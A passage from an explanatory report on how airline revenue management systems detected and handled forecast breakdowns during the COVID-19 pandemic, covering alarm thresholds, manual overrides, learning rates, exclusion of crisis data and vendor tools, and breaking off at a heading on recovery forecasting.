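Adding the routes together makes a change that affects all of them quicker to detect. Suppose 100 routes each have 100 expected bookings, with a standard deviation of 10. A 5% fall is half a standard deviation on each route, so it takes an average of 38 weeks to detect. If the routes vary independently, their total has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of only 100. The same 5% fall is then five standard deviations, and the average wait is less than two weeks. Holidays and bad weather affect many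 real routes at once, so the gain would be smaller. For the pandemic, Vinod recommended starting with revenue for the whole system and then looking for the markets responsible for a change, whereas analysts had traditionally worked through individual flights.

An operator can also choose the threshold by experiment. For weather warnings, *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proposes running CUSUM on resampled records from uneventful periods and adjusting the threshold until false alarms are as rare as the operator wants. This works only if those records resemble the conditions in which the detector will run. An airline that set its threshold on 2019 data might have had constant alarms in 2021, when bookings were more erratic even in quiet weeks.

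Some versions of CUSUM also require the operator to know what errors look like under abnormal conditions. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies one to the errors of models that predict movement in traffic. Each new error adds to the total according to how much more likely it is under abnormal conditions than under normal ones. This detects changes quickly when the operator has that knowledge, but in March 2020 no airline had a sample of pandemic errors to use.

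The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much harm each does. In *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, a Bank of England working paper, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) point out that standard tests put a lot of weight on avoiding false alarms and often miss a real breakdown when there are only a few observations. They built a test that takes into account how much harm a miss would do. For the 100-seat flight, missing the collapse cost nothing and missing the rebound cost $4,800. An airline in that position should set a lower threshold for detecting rises than falls, even though most people in 2020 were worried about falls.

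### Judging whether the change will last

An alarm shows that the forecast has been wrong, but the operator also has to decide what kind of change caused the error. Suppose weekly bookings come in 20 below forecast. If bookings match the forecast for the next two weeks, the first week was an outlier. If they are 20 below again in both weeks, demand has moved to a new level. If they are 40 and then 60 below, demand is on a new downward trend and a one-time correction will soon be out of date.

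Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a quick test for telling these cases apart. They first add a separate correction for each recent error, which brings the forecast back in line with recent data. Then they check whether a change in level or a change in trend can replace those corrections. They applied the test to UK inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022 while the Bank of England made large forecast errors. They think a run of growing errors in the same direction most likely comes from a sudden shift.

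The test can show that a change has lasted so far, but an airline selling seats months ahead also needs to know how long it will continue. In 2020, container import forecasters had seen their errors and still expected the surge to end by December. An airline analyst in April 2020 similarly had to judge when borders would reopen, with no comparable closure in the booking history.

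## Overriding the system by hand

Once an airline decides that a change in demand will last, its analysts can correct the RM system's forecast, restrict prices or seats directly, or stop using the forecast altogether, rather than wait for the system to adjust. Stronger overrides give analysts more control but discard more of what the system may still predict correctly, such as which days will be busiest.

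### Adjusting the forecast

The mildest override leaves the system running and corrects its forecast. Analysts who use PROS's software can do this with "influences", which raise or lower the forecast. In Jander's example, a market stays open but demand collapses for ten weeks. The analyst excludes those weeks from the history and applies a modest upward influence to the next quarter to allow for a rebound. The optimiser then calculates bid prices as usual, so one adjustment can correct many flights.

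People can sometimes make this correction earlier than the software because the software waits to see whether a change lasts. Bacon explains in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management* that an analyst may already know from a schedule change or local news that it will last.

Adjustments go wrong when the system's own forecast moves. Suppose the system forecasts 8 high-fare customers, and an analyst who expects 24 triples the forecast. If the system then learns from new bookings and raises its own forecast to 24, the tripled forecast becomes 72. Entering 24 as a fixed number avoids this, but the forecast stays at 24 even if demand reaches 40. Somebody has to keep checking the overrides. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) describes a retail process in which staff applied rules every week for removing them.

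Adjusting forecasts by hand takes a lot of time. In the companies covered by *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, staff adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts on average. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. Four forecasters at a retailer adjusted only about 8% of their forecasts, but they had over 26,000 between them each week, so each forecaster still made more than 500 adjustments a week.

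Adjusting the forecast is also a clumsy way to hold prices up when flights are mostly empty. If the 100-seat flight with fares of $300 and $150 has 80 unsold seats, Littlewood's rule keeps the $150 fare open unless forecast high-fare demand exceeds about 80 customers. An analyst who expected 8 high-fare customers would have to enter a forecast ten times too high to close the $150 fare.

### Price floors and fixed booking limits

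An airline can override the system directly with a price floor. It sets a minimum bid price or withdraws its cheapest fares, and the system works as before above that level. Early in the pandemic, Guerrini and colleagues advised travel companies to adopt crisis pricing policies and develop criteria for overriding their revenue management systems, but did not suggest specific criteria. They worried about analysts as well as algorithms, because analysts often favour volume when setting prices, which could start a race to the bottom.

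One floor can cover a whole market, so it takes little work to apply. It also has less effect as flights fill up, because bid prices rise above it. The right level is hard to choose. In the earlier example, 8 people would pay $300 but buy the $150 ticket along with 12 others, and the airline earns $3,000. A floor that closes the $150 fare cuts that to $2,400. It would raise revenue only if fewer than 8 people were willing to pay $150 but not $300.

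A fare floor can also cost money in ordinary markets. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, used two years of data and the pricing code from a large, unnamed US airline. According to the airline's own demand models, its cheapest fares were often so low that raising them would have increased revenue. When the researchers simulated removing those fares, seats sold fell by 23.5% and revenue by 4.9%. The demand models treated each flight as if customers had no other flight to choose, so they gave the wrong level for the floor.

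Analysts can also set the booking limits directly. On the rebound flight described earlier, the system forecast 8 high-fare customers, but 40 came. Capping the $150 fare at 60 seats would have raised revenue from $16,200 to $21,000.

A fixed limit does what the analyst intended regardless of the forecast, but it does not adjust to later changes. If the airline switches to a 150-seat aircraft and the limit stays at 60, the flight leaves with 50 empty seats that might have sold for $7,500.

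Setting limits by hand also takes far more work than setting a floor. An airline with 500 flights a day, each on sale for 100 days, has 50,000 departures to manage. If an analyst needs three minutes for each, checking them all once takes 2,500 hours, or a week's work for more than 60 people. For this reason, Guerrini and colleagues warned against staying manual. They recommended recalibrating the system and having analysts focus on the flights where changes would bring in the most money.

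### Switching the forecast off

United went further and decided to "turn off" its forecasts in the early phases of the pandemic, which its slides describe as a time of "excess capacity". This makes sense while aircraft are mostly empty, because the bid price would be near zero and the airline would sell a seat to anyone who wanted one, with or without a forecast. It also prevents an old forecast from closing cheap fares on empty flights, and saves analysts from correcting thousands of forecasts at a time when resources were, in United's words, "sharply limited". The slides give no dates for the decision and no estimate of its effect on revenue.

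The risk comes when flights fill up again. Without a forecast, the airline has no basis for holding seats for late high-fare customers, and it may sell every seat at low fares before anyone notices that demand has returned.

Many other airlines kept forecasting but had people do it. INFORMS reported in February 2021 that many had initially gone back to a manual process or started using shopping data. Even before the pandemic, airline forecasts were often based partly on statistical models but mostly on expert judgement, according to *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* (Franses, 2010). A manual forecast lets the optimiser keep protecting seats, and the forecaster can account for things missing from the booking history, such as a planned border reopening.

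Manual decisions also depend on how people feel about risk. INFORMS (2011) describes a cruise line where some analysts filled ships early to avoid empty cabins, while others held cabins too long for late customers who would pay more, and were left with empty cabins or a last-minute sale. Both approaches reduced revenue. Managers had to approve every price, so their attitudes to risk also affected the result.

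### Rules that need no forecast

An airline can also control fares using only the bookings it already has. In Bacon's two examples, the airline closes class S, a low fare, if a flight is 80% booked 14 days before departure, and opens it if the flight is less than 50% booked 21 days before departure. In *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, Constantin (2026) mentions another rule of thumb, raising fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full.

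Software can apply such rules to every flight, and anyone can understand them. Bacon says most academics advise against them, but he thinks they can help when demand is particularly hard to forecast.

However, the thresholds assume a normal booking curve. In late 2020 passengers booked only about ten days ahead, so a flight could be almost empty 14 days before departure and still fill up. Bacon's rules would have left class S open on such a flight until the last seat was sold.

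The table compares the overrides on the 100-seat flight. In the collapse, 8 high-fare and 12 low-fare customers want to fly. In the rebound, 40 high-fare and at least 100 low-fare customers want to fly, and the low-fare customers book first. High-fare customers pay $300 even if the cheap fare is open.

| Override | Revenue in collapse | Revenue in rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None (system expects 8 high-fare customers) | $4,200 | $16,200 |
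| Raise the high-fare forecast to 40 | $4,200 | $21,000 |
| Set a price floor that closes the $150 fare | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Limit the $150 fare to 60 seats | $4,200 | $21,000 |
| Switch the forecast off and open all fares | $4,200 | $15,000 |
| Close the $150 fare when 80% of seats are sold | $4,200 | $18,000 |
| Same rule, checked only 14 days out, with everyone booking later | $4,200 | $15,000 |

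In the collapse, switching the forecast off costs nothing, which supports United's decision while it had too many seats. In the rebound, the corrected forecast and the booking limit earn the most, but only because the analyst knew that 40 high-fare customers would come. An analyst who expected 20 would have earned the airline $18,000, the same as the simple 80% rule.

### Vinod's proposal

Vinod argued that past demand for individual flights was no longer a good guide to future demand, so an airline should compare a few revenue measures with its plan and intervene by hand when they fell short. He modelled the method on sales and operations planning, which retailers and computer makers use to keep supply in line with demand. He rejected older "robust" methods, which are designed to cope with uncertain demand, because they tend to be too cautious and miss revenue.

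The airline first decides which measures to monitor, how often, and for which groups of routes. Analysts step in when a measure crosses its threshold and triggers an alert.

If the alert is that revenue is below target, analysts find out whether the airline is selling too few tickets or selling them too cheaply. An airline that planned to carry 1,000 passengers at $200 and took in only $150,000 may have sold 750 tickets at $200 or 1,000 at $150, and the two problems need different remedies. In Vinod's example, the airline has sold too few tickets. The analysts trace the shortfall to particular markets, then use a decision tree to look for the cause in each one. A competitor may have cut its price, sales in Tokyo may be weak, or the airline may expect more than 60% of its seats to fly empty.

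Analysts then choose an action, which another department may have to carry out. To increase demand, the airline can match the competitor's price, offer promotional fares, pay travel agents more commission or release more seats to consolidators, who resell tickets. To reduce supply, it can cut flights or use smaller aircraft. Analysts can test the action first in a what-if analysis, and the results feed back into the monitoring. Vinod expected demand changes to show up quickly and capacity changes to take a few weeks.

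Vinod published the proposal without a field test, and it relies on forecasts more than it seems to. A revenue target is partly a forecast, and so is the estimate that 60% of seats will fly empty. Another branch of the decision tree checks whether bookings are behind their historical average, and in 2020 nearly every flight would have been behind. As Guerrini and colleagues warned, promotional fares achieve little when nobody wants to travel.

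The proposal's main advantage is that it saves labour, because analysts review only the markets causing the shortfall instead of checking 50,000 departures one by one.

### Whether analysts' adjustments help

In *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (2003), Zeni used an experiment at US Airways to try to measure analysts' contribution separately from that of the RM system. Zeni found that analysts added up to 3% to revenue, which is large compared with the 4% to 5% or so that van Ryzin and Talluri attribute to RM as a whole. But 3% is the top of the estimate, and the data come from one airline long before the pandemic.

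Evidence for human involvement also comes from a large field experiment outside the airline industry. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92% higher on average when people adjusted the inputs to an automated forecast for stocked products than with automation alone.

Studies of accuracy are less encouraging. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) examined six datasets from several industries and found that only about half of the adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias. Downward adjustments generally did better than upward ones. The adjustment worth making on the 100-seat flight was upward, so an airline in a recovery may need the kind people are worse at.

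A less accurate forecast can still bring in more money. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that analysts at the airline they studied deliberately inflated forecasts to raise prices. The forecasts were 15% higher than actual bookings on average. The gap shrank from nearly 25% early in the booking period to 8% close to departure. The inflated forecasts offset the airline's pricing software's tendency to undervalue seats, which arises partly because the software ignores the airline's other flights. In simulations, reducing the inflation lowered revenue, while increasing it by more than 50% raised revenue by less than 1%.

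The analysts' correction was therefore close to the best available for that software, though it would have counted as an error in an accuracy report. But the simulations covered only 39 routes on which no other airline flew nonstop. The correction also helps only when seats are scarce, because raising a forecast from 8 high-fare customers to 9 changes nothing on a flight with 80 empty seats.

Sanders and Ritzman (1991), in *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts*, compared the two approaches on real business data. People were better at estimating the start, size and duration of a temporary change, while statistical methods were better when nothing changed. A simple rule for switching between the two significantly reduced forecast error.

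*Demand Forecasting Behavior* reports a laboratory experiment in which people forecast from past data. They overreacted to their forecast errors when conditions were fairly stable and reacted too little when conditions were unstable. These mistakes hurt their performance more in the stable conditions.

Both studies suggest that analysts should leave the system alone in calm periods, but their findings are less reassuring about manual overrides during a regime shift. Sanders and Ritzman found in favour of human judgement when changes were temporary, and in 2020 the container import forecasters wrongly treated a lasting change as temporary. They also raised their later forecasts too slowly, the same underreaction seen in the laboratory experiment.

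### Measurements from the pandemic

There appears to be no published measurement of whether the overrides that airlines or freight companies made between 2020 and 2022 helped. The closest figures come from hotels, and they show only how often people intervened. At the end of 2020, the hotel marketing association HSMAI and the consultancy ZS surveyed 145 revenue managers at US properties. They reported overriding their systems' recommendations about 39% of the time on average, and 67% of the time at casinos, according to ZS's *Are revenue managers spending enough time actually generating revenue?*

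ZS thought this was too often. It argued that most systems should have caught up after six to eight months, and suspected that many managers overrode prices because they were uncomfortable questioning how the system had set them. But the survey didn't compare revenue with and without overrides, so it can't show whether 39% was too high.

Airlines may not have kept the data needed to tell whether manual overrides improved their forecasts. Reuters Events' *How to forecast more accurately* explains that an analyst's forecast often replaces the system's forecast, which is then lost.

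Saving both the system's forecast and the analyst's would help, but sales can't test them fairly because they depend on which forecast the airline followed. On the rebound flight, if the airline follows the system's forecast of 8, it limits high-fare sales to 8, and an analyst who correctly expected 40 appears to have been badly wrong. Applying the override to a random half of similar flights and comparing revenue between the two halves would be a better test.

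Overrides also affect what the system learns. Cohen, Chen, Miao and Wang studied this for systems that recommend prices to a manager, who can accept or change them. CRA's *Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing* summarises their finding that people and algorithms can do better together than either alone. This works only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to help it learn, but is not so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's benefit.

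### Control over AI pricing in 2026

Airlines have since automated more of these decisions. In July 2026, Constantin reported that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic were replacing analysts' spreadsheets and rules of thumb with AI pricing systems. The systems use dozens of variables to adjust fares continuously. They mostly raise fares on busy routes, but they can also cut fares on quiet routes to fill empty seats. If demand collapsed as it did in 2020, those cuts could be the futile discounts that Guerrini and colleagues warned about.

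Some airlines also want their analysts to intervene less. PROS says JetBlue has relied less on manual overrides since adopting PROS's RM software. In an interview that PROS published, a JetBlue speaker looked forward to a forecast the team could trust and would spend less time overriding. This is a vendor's account of a customer, and although fewer overrides show that analysts trust the forecast more, they don't show that it is right after a shock.

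Analysts who use PROS's software can overrule it. They can adjust forecasts, exclude periods from the history, and mark a day's no-show data as bad, for example after a storm. The software ignores cancelled flights automatically, but Jander leaves most other decisions to analysts, so the airline still needs people who will notice when something is wrong.

It is less clear how far the systems at Delta and Virgin Atlantic can move a fare before a person has to approve it, or whether analysts can switch them off for a single market. Those controls would matter in a crisis, because a system that reprices continuously can repeat a mistake across thousands of flights before anyone reviews it. An airline that had cut its analyst team would also find it harder to set fares by hand.

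Automated systems can also learn from overrides. Bacon describes a conference talk in which easyJet explained how machine learning could do this, so that the software would eventually make the same adjustments automatically. He warned that the software would copy bad overrides too unless it could distinguish the ones that had added value. Airlines that did not save their original forecasts in 2020 would find it hard to tell which of that year's overrides are worth copying.

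## Protecting the history and resetting the learning rate

An analyst could override a forecast to correct the price of a flight in April 2020, but that month's low bookings still entered the booking history, and the system could use them a year later to forecast April 2021. Airlines therefore also had to decide which bookings their forecasting systems should learn from, and how quickly.

Early in the pandemic, PROS described a dilemma in using current bookings to forecast demand. A forecasting model needs these bookings to track a collapse in demand, but it also uses them to estimate the seasonal pattern. The more closely it tracks the collapse, the more strongly it will predict another one at the same time next year. Leaving those bookings out protects next year's forecast but keeps next week's far too high.

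### Fast and slow learning

PROS's software sets its learning rate through "drift parameters". PROS's *COVID Task Force 6* explains that they control how quickly the influence of old data decays, and that the decay is exponential. Exponential smoothing, the simplest method of this kind, shows what a change in the rate does:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest bookings − old estimate)

The weight w is the learning rate. Suppose a route's weekly bookings fall from 100 to 20 for 12 weeks, then recover to 70.

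| Weekly weight | Estimate at the end of the crisis (actual 20) | Estimate four weeks into the recovery (actual 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| 0.3 throughout | 21.1 | 58.3 |
| 0.1 in the crisis, 0.3 afterwards | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Crisis excluded, 0.1 afterwards | 100 | 89.7 |
| Crisis excluded, 0.3 afterwards | 100 | 77.2 |

With a weight of 0.1, the estimate is still more than twice actual bookings after 12 weeks. With a weight of 0.3, it is nearly right by then and is also closer in the recovery, even though it has further to climb. Learning slowly in the crisis and quickly afterwards gives the smallest error in the recovery. PROS also thought changing the learning rate might help more once lockdowns had ended and bookings were arriving steadily.

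If the airline excludes the crisis data, its estimate is five times too high while the crisis lasts. If it then uses a weight of 0.3 after the crisis, the estimate falls to 77.2 within four weeks, which is closer to 70 than it would be if the airline had used that weight throughout.

PROS's usual learning period of 8 to 16 weeks corresponds to weights between these two. If we count a forecaster as adapted once it has closed 90% of the gap, 8 weeks corresponds to a weight of 0.25 and 16 weeks to about 0.13.

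A fast learning rate makes the estimate less accurate in calm periods. If weekly bookings vary randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.3 when the latest week gets a weight of 0.1 and 4.2 when it gets a weight of 0.3. A single week with 20 bookings lowers an estimate of 100 to 92 with the smaller weight and to 76 with the larger one.

PROS suggested lowering the learning rate for a shock lasting only a few weeks, so that the forecast hardly changed, and then correcting the affected weeks by hand the following year. It rejected this approach for the pandemic, which had no foreseeable end, because the forecast would have stayed wrong for months and analysts would have had too many weeks to correct.

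PROS's *Why Airline Revenue Management is Critical in Times of Change* says that, besides the learning rate, the company's customers can choose which seasonal cycles the forecaster looks for and how much bookings at one point before departure affect the forecast for another. The second setting mattered in 2020 because passengers were booking later.

### What one bad year does to the seasonal pattern

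Suppose an airline forecasts bookings for a week in April by averaging the same week over the last three years. If it had 100 bookings in 2018, 100 in 2019 and 20 in the crisis year of 2020, its forecast for 2021 is 73. If demand returns to 100, the forecast is 27 too low, which is a costly error when flights fill up again. The crisis year also stays in the average for the 2022 and 2023 forecasts.

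If demand recovered only to 70, a forecast of 73 for April would be nearly right, but only by coincidence. A week in January 2020, before the collapse, still had 100 bookings, so the January average is 100, and the airline would forecast 100 for January even if both weeks now had 70 bookings. Excluding the crisis corrects the seasonal pattern by making the two weeks equal again, at 100. The airline still has to estimate the new level of demand from another source.

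### Excluding data by route

PROS's airline customers could stop the software from updating its stored history for chosen dates, routes and points of sale (the markets where tickets are bought). One way was to mark the lockdown as a holiday or special event in the software's ordinary settings, as an analyst would mark Easter. But the software doesn't allow two events to overlap on the same route, and a lockdown lasting months would probably overlap with holidays the airline had already entered.

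PROS therefore recommended excluding data through a separate file, which can cover any dates. PROS calls this "censoring", a confusing name because statisticians use the same word for demand hidden by closed fare classes. The airline had to keep the file because a forecaster later restarted without it would learn from the excluded weeks.

An airline can exclude bookings for just one origin and destination, while PROS's learning rate applies to the whole system. An airline whose domestic routes were recovering could set a fast learning rate and exclude bookings only on international routes that were still closed.

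About a year into the pandemic, PROS found that some of its customers were still excluding data for many markets, some had mostly stopped, and others had never excluded data on a large scale.

### Removing data too late

Airlines had little time to decide whether to keep a bad week out of the history used by PROS's airline forecaster. The forecaster doesn't store all the raw bookings, because that would slow it down. It summarises the history in a set of parameters and commits the summary to storage, typically after seven days. After that, an airline can't simply delete the week.

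In the smoothing example, an estimate of 42.6 could come from 12 weeks at 20 bookings after a level of 100, or from a long period at about 43. Forecasters who have only the estimate cannot tell which happened or recover the original 100. With the weekly bookings, they can drop the 12 bad weeks and recalculate.

An airline that missed the seven-day window could rebuild the summaries for a few important routes. It could also restart the whole forecaster, which meant a long warm-up while the software regenerated every summary. PROS thought it might be more practical to start excluding data straight away and accept some contamination. A higher learning rate contaminates the estimate faster, so analysts have less time to act. In the example, an airline that starts excluding data after three weeks has an estimate of 78.3 if the learning rate is 0.1, but 47.4 if it is 0.3.

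Car rental companies had an easier choice because PROS's simpler forecaster for them stores the raw history and restarts every night. They marked one week of lockdown as a special event and repeated the mark each week until reservations resumed. If the method worked badly, they could delete the event and restart without harm. PROS says the method gave accurate short-term forecasts without manual corrections, but offers no figures.

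### Choosing the rate and when to stop excluding

In 2021 PROS began recommending settings to airlines that had shared their data with its COVID task force. It used two methods to choose the learning rate.

One way to set the learning rate was to try many values and keep the one that would have produced the smallest forecast errors over recent history. *COVID Task Force 6* calls this "brute force". *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) chose its equivalent setting similarly, by minimising the error over the last year of its training data. How well the chosen rate works depends on how closely the next period resembles the one used to choose it, since a calm year favours a slow rate and a year of sudden changes favours a fast one.

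PROS's other method used a predicted recovery to set the learning rate. If the airline knows its current bookings and has a forecast for some future date, it can calculate the learning rate the forecaster needs to reach the new level in time. Suppose bookings have just risen from 20 to 70, the estimate is still 20, and the airline wants the estimate to be within 5 of the new level in eight weeks. The forecaster has to close 90% of the gap, which takes a learning rate of 0.25. Doing it in four weeks would take a rate of 0.44, and the estimate would swing much more from week to week.

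PROS used similar reasoning to decide when to stop excluding data. Excluding data holds the forecaster's estimate at its old level. Once the forecaster starts learning again, the estimate will fall while actual bookings are rising. The aim is to time the restart so that the two meet at the expected level.

Suppose bookings rise by 5 a week from 20 to 70, the estimate has stayed at 100, and the weight is 0.3.

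| Weekly bookings when learning resumes | Estimate when bookings reach 70 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60.2 |
| 50 | 69.5 |
| 65 | 83.7 |

If learning resumes at 20, the estimate falls too far and has to climb back. If it resumes at 65, there isn't enough time for the estimate to come down. Resuming at 50 works almost perfectly, but only because the airline knew how fast bookings would rise and where they would stop. If a new wave of infections sent bookings back to 20 after the first week, the estimate would fall from 85 to 42 in three weeks, and crisis data would again enter the history.

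Both the stopping rule and the backwards calculation therefore depend on a forecast of the recovery, which PROS built separately. PROS said that some participants had received their new settings and that it was certain the task force had helped. But it gave no comparison of forecast errors before and after, so the only evidence of a benefit is the vendor's own statement.

### Amadeus's Active Forecast Adjustment

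Amadeus froze the part of its database that holds departed flights, so that forecasts continued to use pre-pandemic data. At first, analysts had to correct these forecasts by hand. The company then developed Active Forecast Adjustment (AFA), which corrects them automatically. AFA compares actual with expected bookings for flights still on sale and uses the difference to adjust the forecasts for all future departures in the market.

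Suppose the frozen forecast predicts 1,000 bookings this week across all future flights in a market, but the airline receives only 400. A simple correction would multiply every forecast by 0.4, lowering the forecast for a Friday flight from 90 passengers to 36 and for a Tuesday flight from 60 to 24. Friday would still have 50% more passengers than Tuesday, as in the old data. As demand recovers, the factor can rise to, say, 0.7, and the crisis data will not have changed the seasonal pattern.

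This mostly avoids PROS's dilemma, because current bookings change the level of the forecast but not its shape. It also needs little data, since a few weeks of sales can be enough to estimate one factor for a market. The French electricity researchers used the same principle. They froze the effects their model had already learned and multiplied them by factors they kept re-estimating. They described this as a trade-off between reacting quickly and fitting complicated demand well.

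The method assumes that the shape of demand has not changed. Suppose a factor of 0.4 leads the airline to expect 36 passengers on the Friday flight and 24 on the Tuesday flight, which used to carry business travellers. If the Friday flight now attracts 50 and the Tuesday flight only 10, both forecasts are wrong, but the total is still 60, so the market as a whole shows no error. Booking limits could also keep AFA from detecting a rebound, just as they keep one from appearing in an accuracy report.

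Amadeus later wrote that a forecaster had to be both adaptive and stable, properties it called opposites, and that AFA provided both. This is plausible because AFA separates level from shape, but the level still needs a learning rate. If the airline recalculates the factor from one week's sales, every forecast in the market will move with that week's random variation.

The main evidence for AFA comes from a pilot at Scandinavian Airlines (SAS). Amadeus' *Innovative airline revenue management forecasting gives SAS 30% enhanced accuracy*, a case study from October 2021, covers 922 routes with 91% of the airline's demand. It estimates that accuracy improved by 30% from a "COVID-19 baseline" and that revenue rose by 1%. Erik Westman, who ran revenue management at SAS, expected the gain in accuracy to settle at 10% to 15% in the long term.

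The case study doesn't define the baseline or explain how anyone measured the gain. If the comparison was with an uncorrected 2019 forecast, almost any adjustment for lower demand would have helped. The revenue figure may also be a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Westman's long-term estimate, that 10% to 15% better accuracy brings about 1% more revenue, closely matches the rule that Amadeus takes from its own research. SAS's staff used the system, but their praise for it appears in the vendor's marketing material.

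### Alaska's new system

Alaska Airlines faced the same choice of data while replacing its RM system. Travel bans arrived in the middle of the implementation, according to Amadeus. Alaska loaded only part of its old history and removed the spring 2020 cancellations from the flights it did load. Ger told Skift that the airline wanted "future predictions to represent normal operations".

Alaska's system was new and had no stored estimates to undo, so the airline could decide which data the forecaster would learn from before training began. It could also reverse that decision later, as long as it kept the old records. PROS's customers, by contrast, had to protect systems that were already running and taking in new data every week.

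Limiting the history left Alaska with less information about seasonal patterns. Ger's reasons for leaving data out are also in tension. He excluded old data because they did not represent travel after COVID, and the spring because it did not represent normal operations. Alaska still had to use the remaining flights to represent a market that nobody had yet seen.

AFA could supply some of the missing information about current demand, but Amadeus did not plan to launch it until the last quarter of 2020, after Alaska's system had gone live. There appear to be no published figures on how accurate Alaska's forecasts were. Even if the forecasts improved, the data might not be the reason, because the new system also used other airlines' published fares.

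### Evidence from outside the airlines

Economists tested data exclusion more openly. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used a model of eleven US series, including GDP, unemployment and consumer prices. They estimated its parameters only from data up to January 2020 but started each forecast from the latest available figures. The crisis could therefore change a forecast's starting point without changing the relationships the model had learned.

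Schorfheide and Song published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not adjust them with hindsight. In the second quarter of 2020, their model did much worse than the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. In April, its data did not yet show how severe the downturn was. By June, the model reflected the shock but overestimated how long it would last, so its forecasts were too pessimistic. From July onwards, it was about as accurate as the professionals. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only the data from March to June 2020 and learning from the months that followed.

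Their result supports excluding the worst months, though airlines might need to exclude a longer period because travel stayed far from normal after June. The result also shows a weakness in PROS's method, which makes the forecaster ignore current bookings. The economists kept crisis data out of the model's training but still used it to describe current conditions.

Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, agree that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating a model's parameters, but they object to ignoring those months when forecasting because this may understate uncertainty. They instead assume that shocks were larger in the pandemic and then gradually returned to their usual size. If a forecaster assumes that shocks were five times as large in the crisis year, that year gets one twenty-fifth of the normal weight. The average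 of 100, 100 and a crisis-year value of 20 is then about 98 instead of 73.

Schorfheide and Song tried this method and got similar central forecasts but, in hindsight, unreasonably wide ranges around them. Down-weighting can therefore make forecast ranges too wide, while exclusion can make them too narrow. This matters to an airline because its booking limits can depend on the spread of demand as well as the mean. For example, with fares of $300 and $100 and an expected 40 high-fare customers, Littlewood's rule protects 44 seats for them if the standard deviation is 10 and about 49 if it is 20.

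One hotel study suggests that old booking patterns were still worth keeping. Heo, Viverit and Pereira (2023), in *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*, studied a 32-room hotel on the Italian island of Elba from July to mid-September 2020. The usual method starts with the rooms already booked for a date and adds the further bookings that recent dates have attracted. The researchers averaged the further bookings from 2020 with those from the same time of year in 2015 to 2019, so 2020 had only one-sixth of the weight.

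The average error four weeks ahead fell from 23.9% to 4.6%. The one-day error hardly changed, from 2.3% to 2.1%, because few bookings were still to come. The gain was largest in July, when the four-week error fell from 37.2% to 4.5%. This may be partly because the usual method was then relying on bookings for the quiet weeks before the high season, whereas earlier years showed how July normally fills up.

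The hotel was a favourable case, however, because it was busy that summer while many city hotels that depended on business travellers struggled. Where demand had collapsed, giving five-sixths of the weight to normal years could have produced forecasts that were far too high. Heo and colleagues also started from the rooms already booked, so even at this hotel the forecast relied only partly on old data.

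*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) gives retailers similar advice, warning against training only on post-pandemic data. It proposes splitting the history into the periods before the pandemic, during panic buying and after sales had settled, then deciding how much of each to include. It combines a random sample of the older observations with the recent ones. This suits a model that treats each sale as a separate example, but it could leave gaps in a seasonal pattern.

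### Comparing the options

| Option | Speed | Stability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning rate | Follows a collapse or recovery within weeks | Reacts to random variation and damages next year's pattern | The setting is easy to change, but what the system has learned stays |
| Slower learning rate | Slow in both directions | Good for a shock of a few weeks | Same as above |
| Data exclusion by route | No reaction to the excluded weeks | Protects the seasonal pattern | Easy with raw data, hard once the summaries are stored |
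| Active Forecast Adjustment | Corrects all departures from recent sales | Keeps the old pattern, even if it has changed | The frozen history stays intact |
| Limited history in a new system | Depends on the new forecaster | Has little data on the seasons | Possible if the airline keeps its old records |

An airline that doesn't know whether a change will last should strongly favor choices it can reverse. Keeping the raw bookings takes storage and computing time, but it lets analysts exclude a month now and restore it later if it turns out to be the start of a new market. Where possible, using recent data for the level but not the pattern, as the economists did, is also better than having to choose between next week's forecast and next year's.

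### Manual exclusion in 2026

In March 2026, PROS's Jander was still advising analysts to exclude disrupted periods by hand, so that the forecaster treats those weeks as missing rather than as evidence of low demand. He set no limit on how long the exclusion should last, and said many airlines exclude several months and then reassess. He also warned that passengers rebooking after mass cancellations can make later flights look more popular than they are.

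In *Beyond the Shock*, a companion article, Jander writes that overreacting to a disruption can be as harmful as doing nothing. He says airlines can change how quickly the system responds, but should do so deliberately. Garrow and colleagues report that several airlines expressed a similar preference at a 2021 conference, saying they did not want RM systems optimised for extremely rare events.

*Beyond the Shock* also says that modern systems are designed to identify and isolate abnormal demand. According to the March article, though, an analyst has to mark any market where demand collapsed but flights kept operating. An airline that expected the system to find these markets by itself could let months of bad data into its history.

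Under Jander's test, analysts exclude bookings that don't reflect the demand they expect to return. This works for an ash cloud or a storm, but not for a regime shift. If bookings fall from 100 to 70 and stay there, the forecast will be 30 too high for as long as analysts exclude the new bookings and wait for a return to 100.

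## Forecasting the recovery and handing control back

An airline that has excluded crisis data or started setting its forecasts by hand eventually has to decide when to return to its normal forecasting process. That depends on how far and how fast travel recovers, which was hard to predict from booking history in 2020. PROS built a separate model to forecast the recovery, and Air Canada developed a test for when an automated forecast was fit to use again.

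### PROS's recovery model

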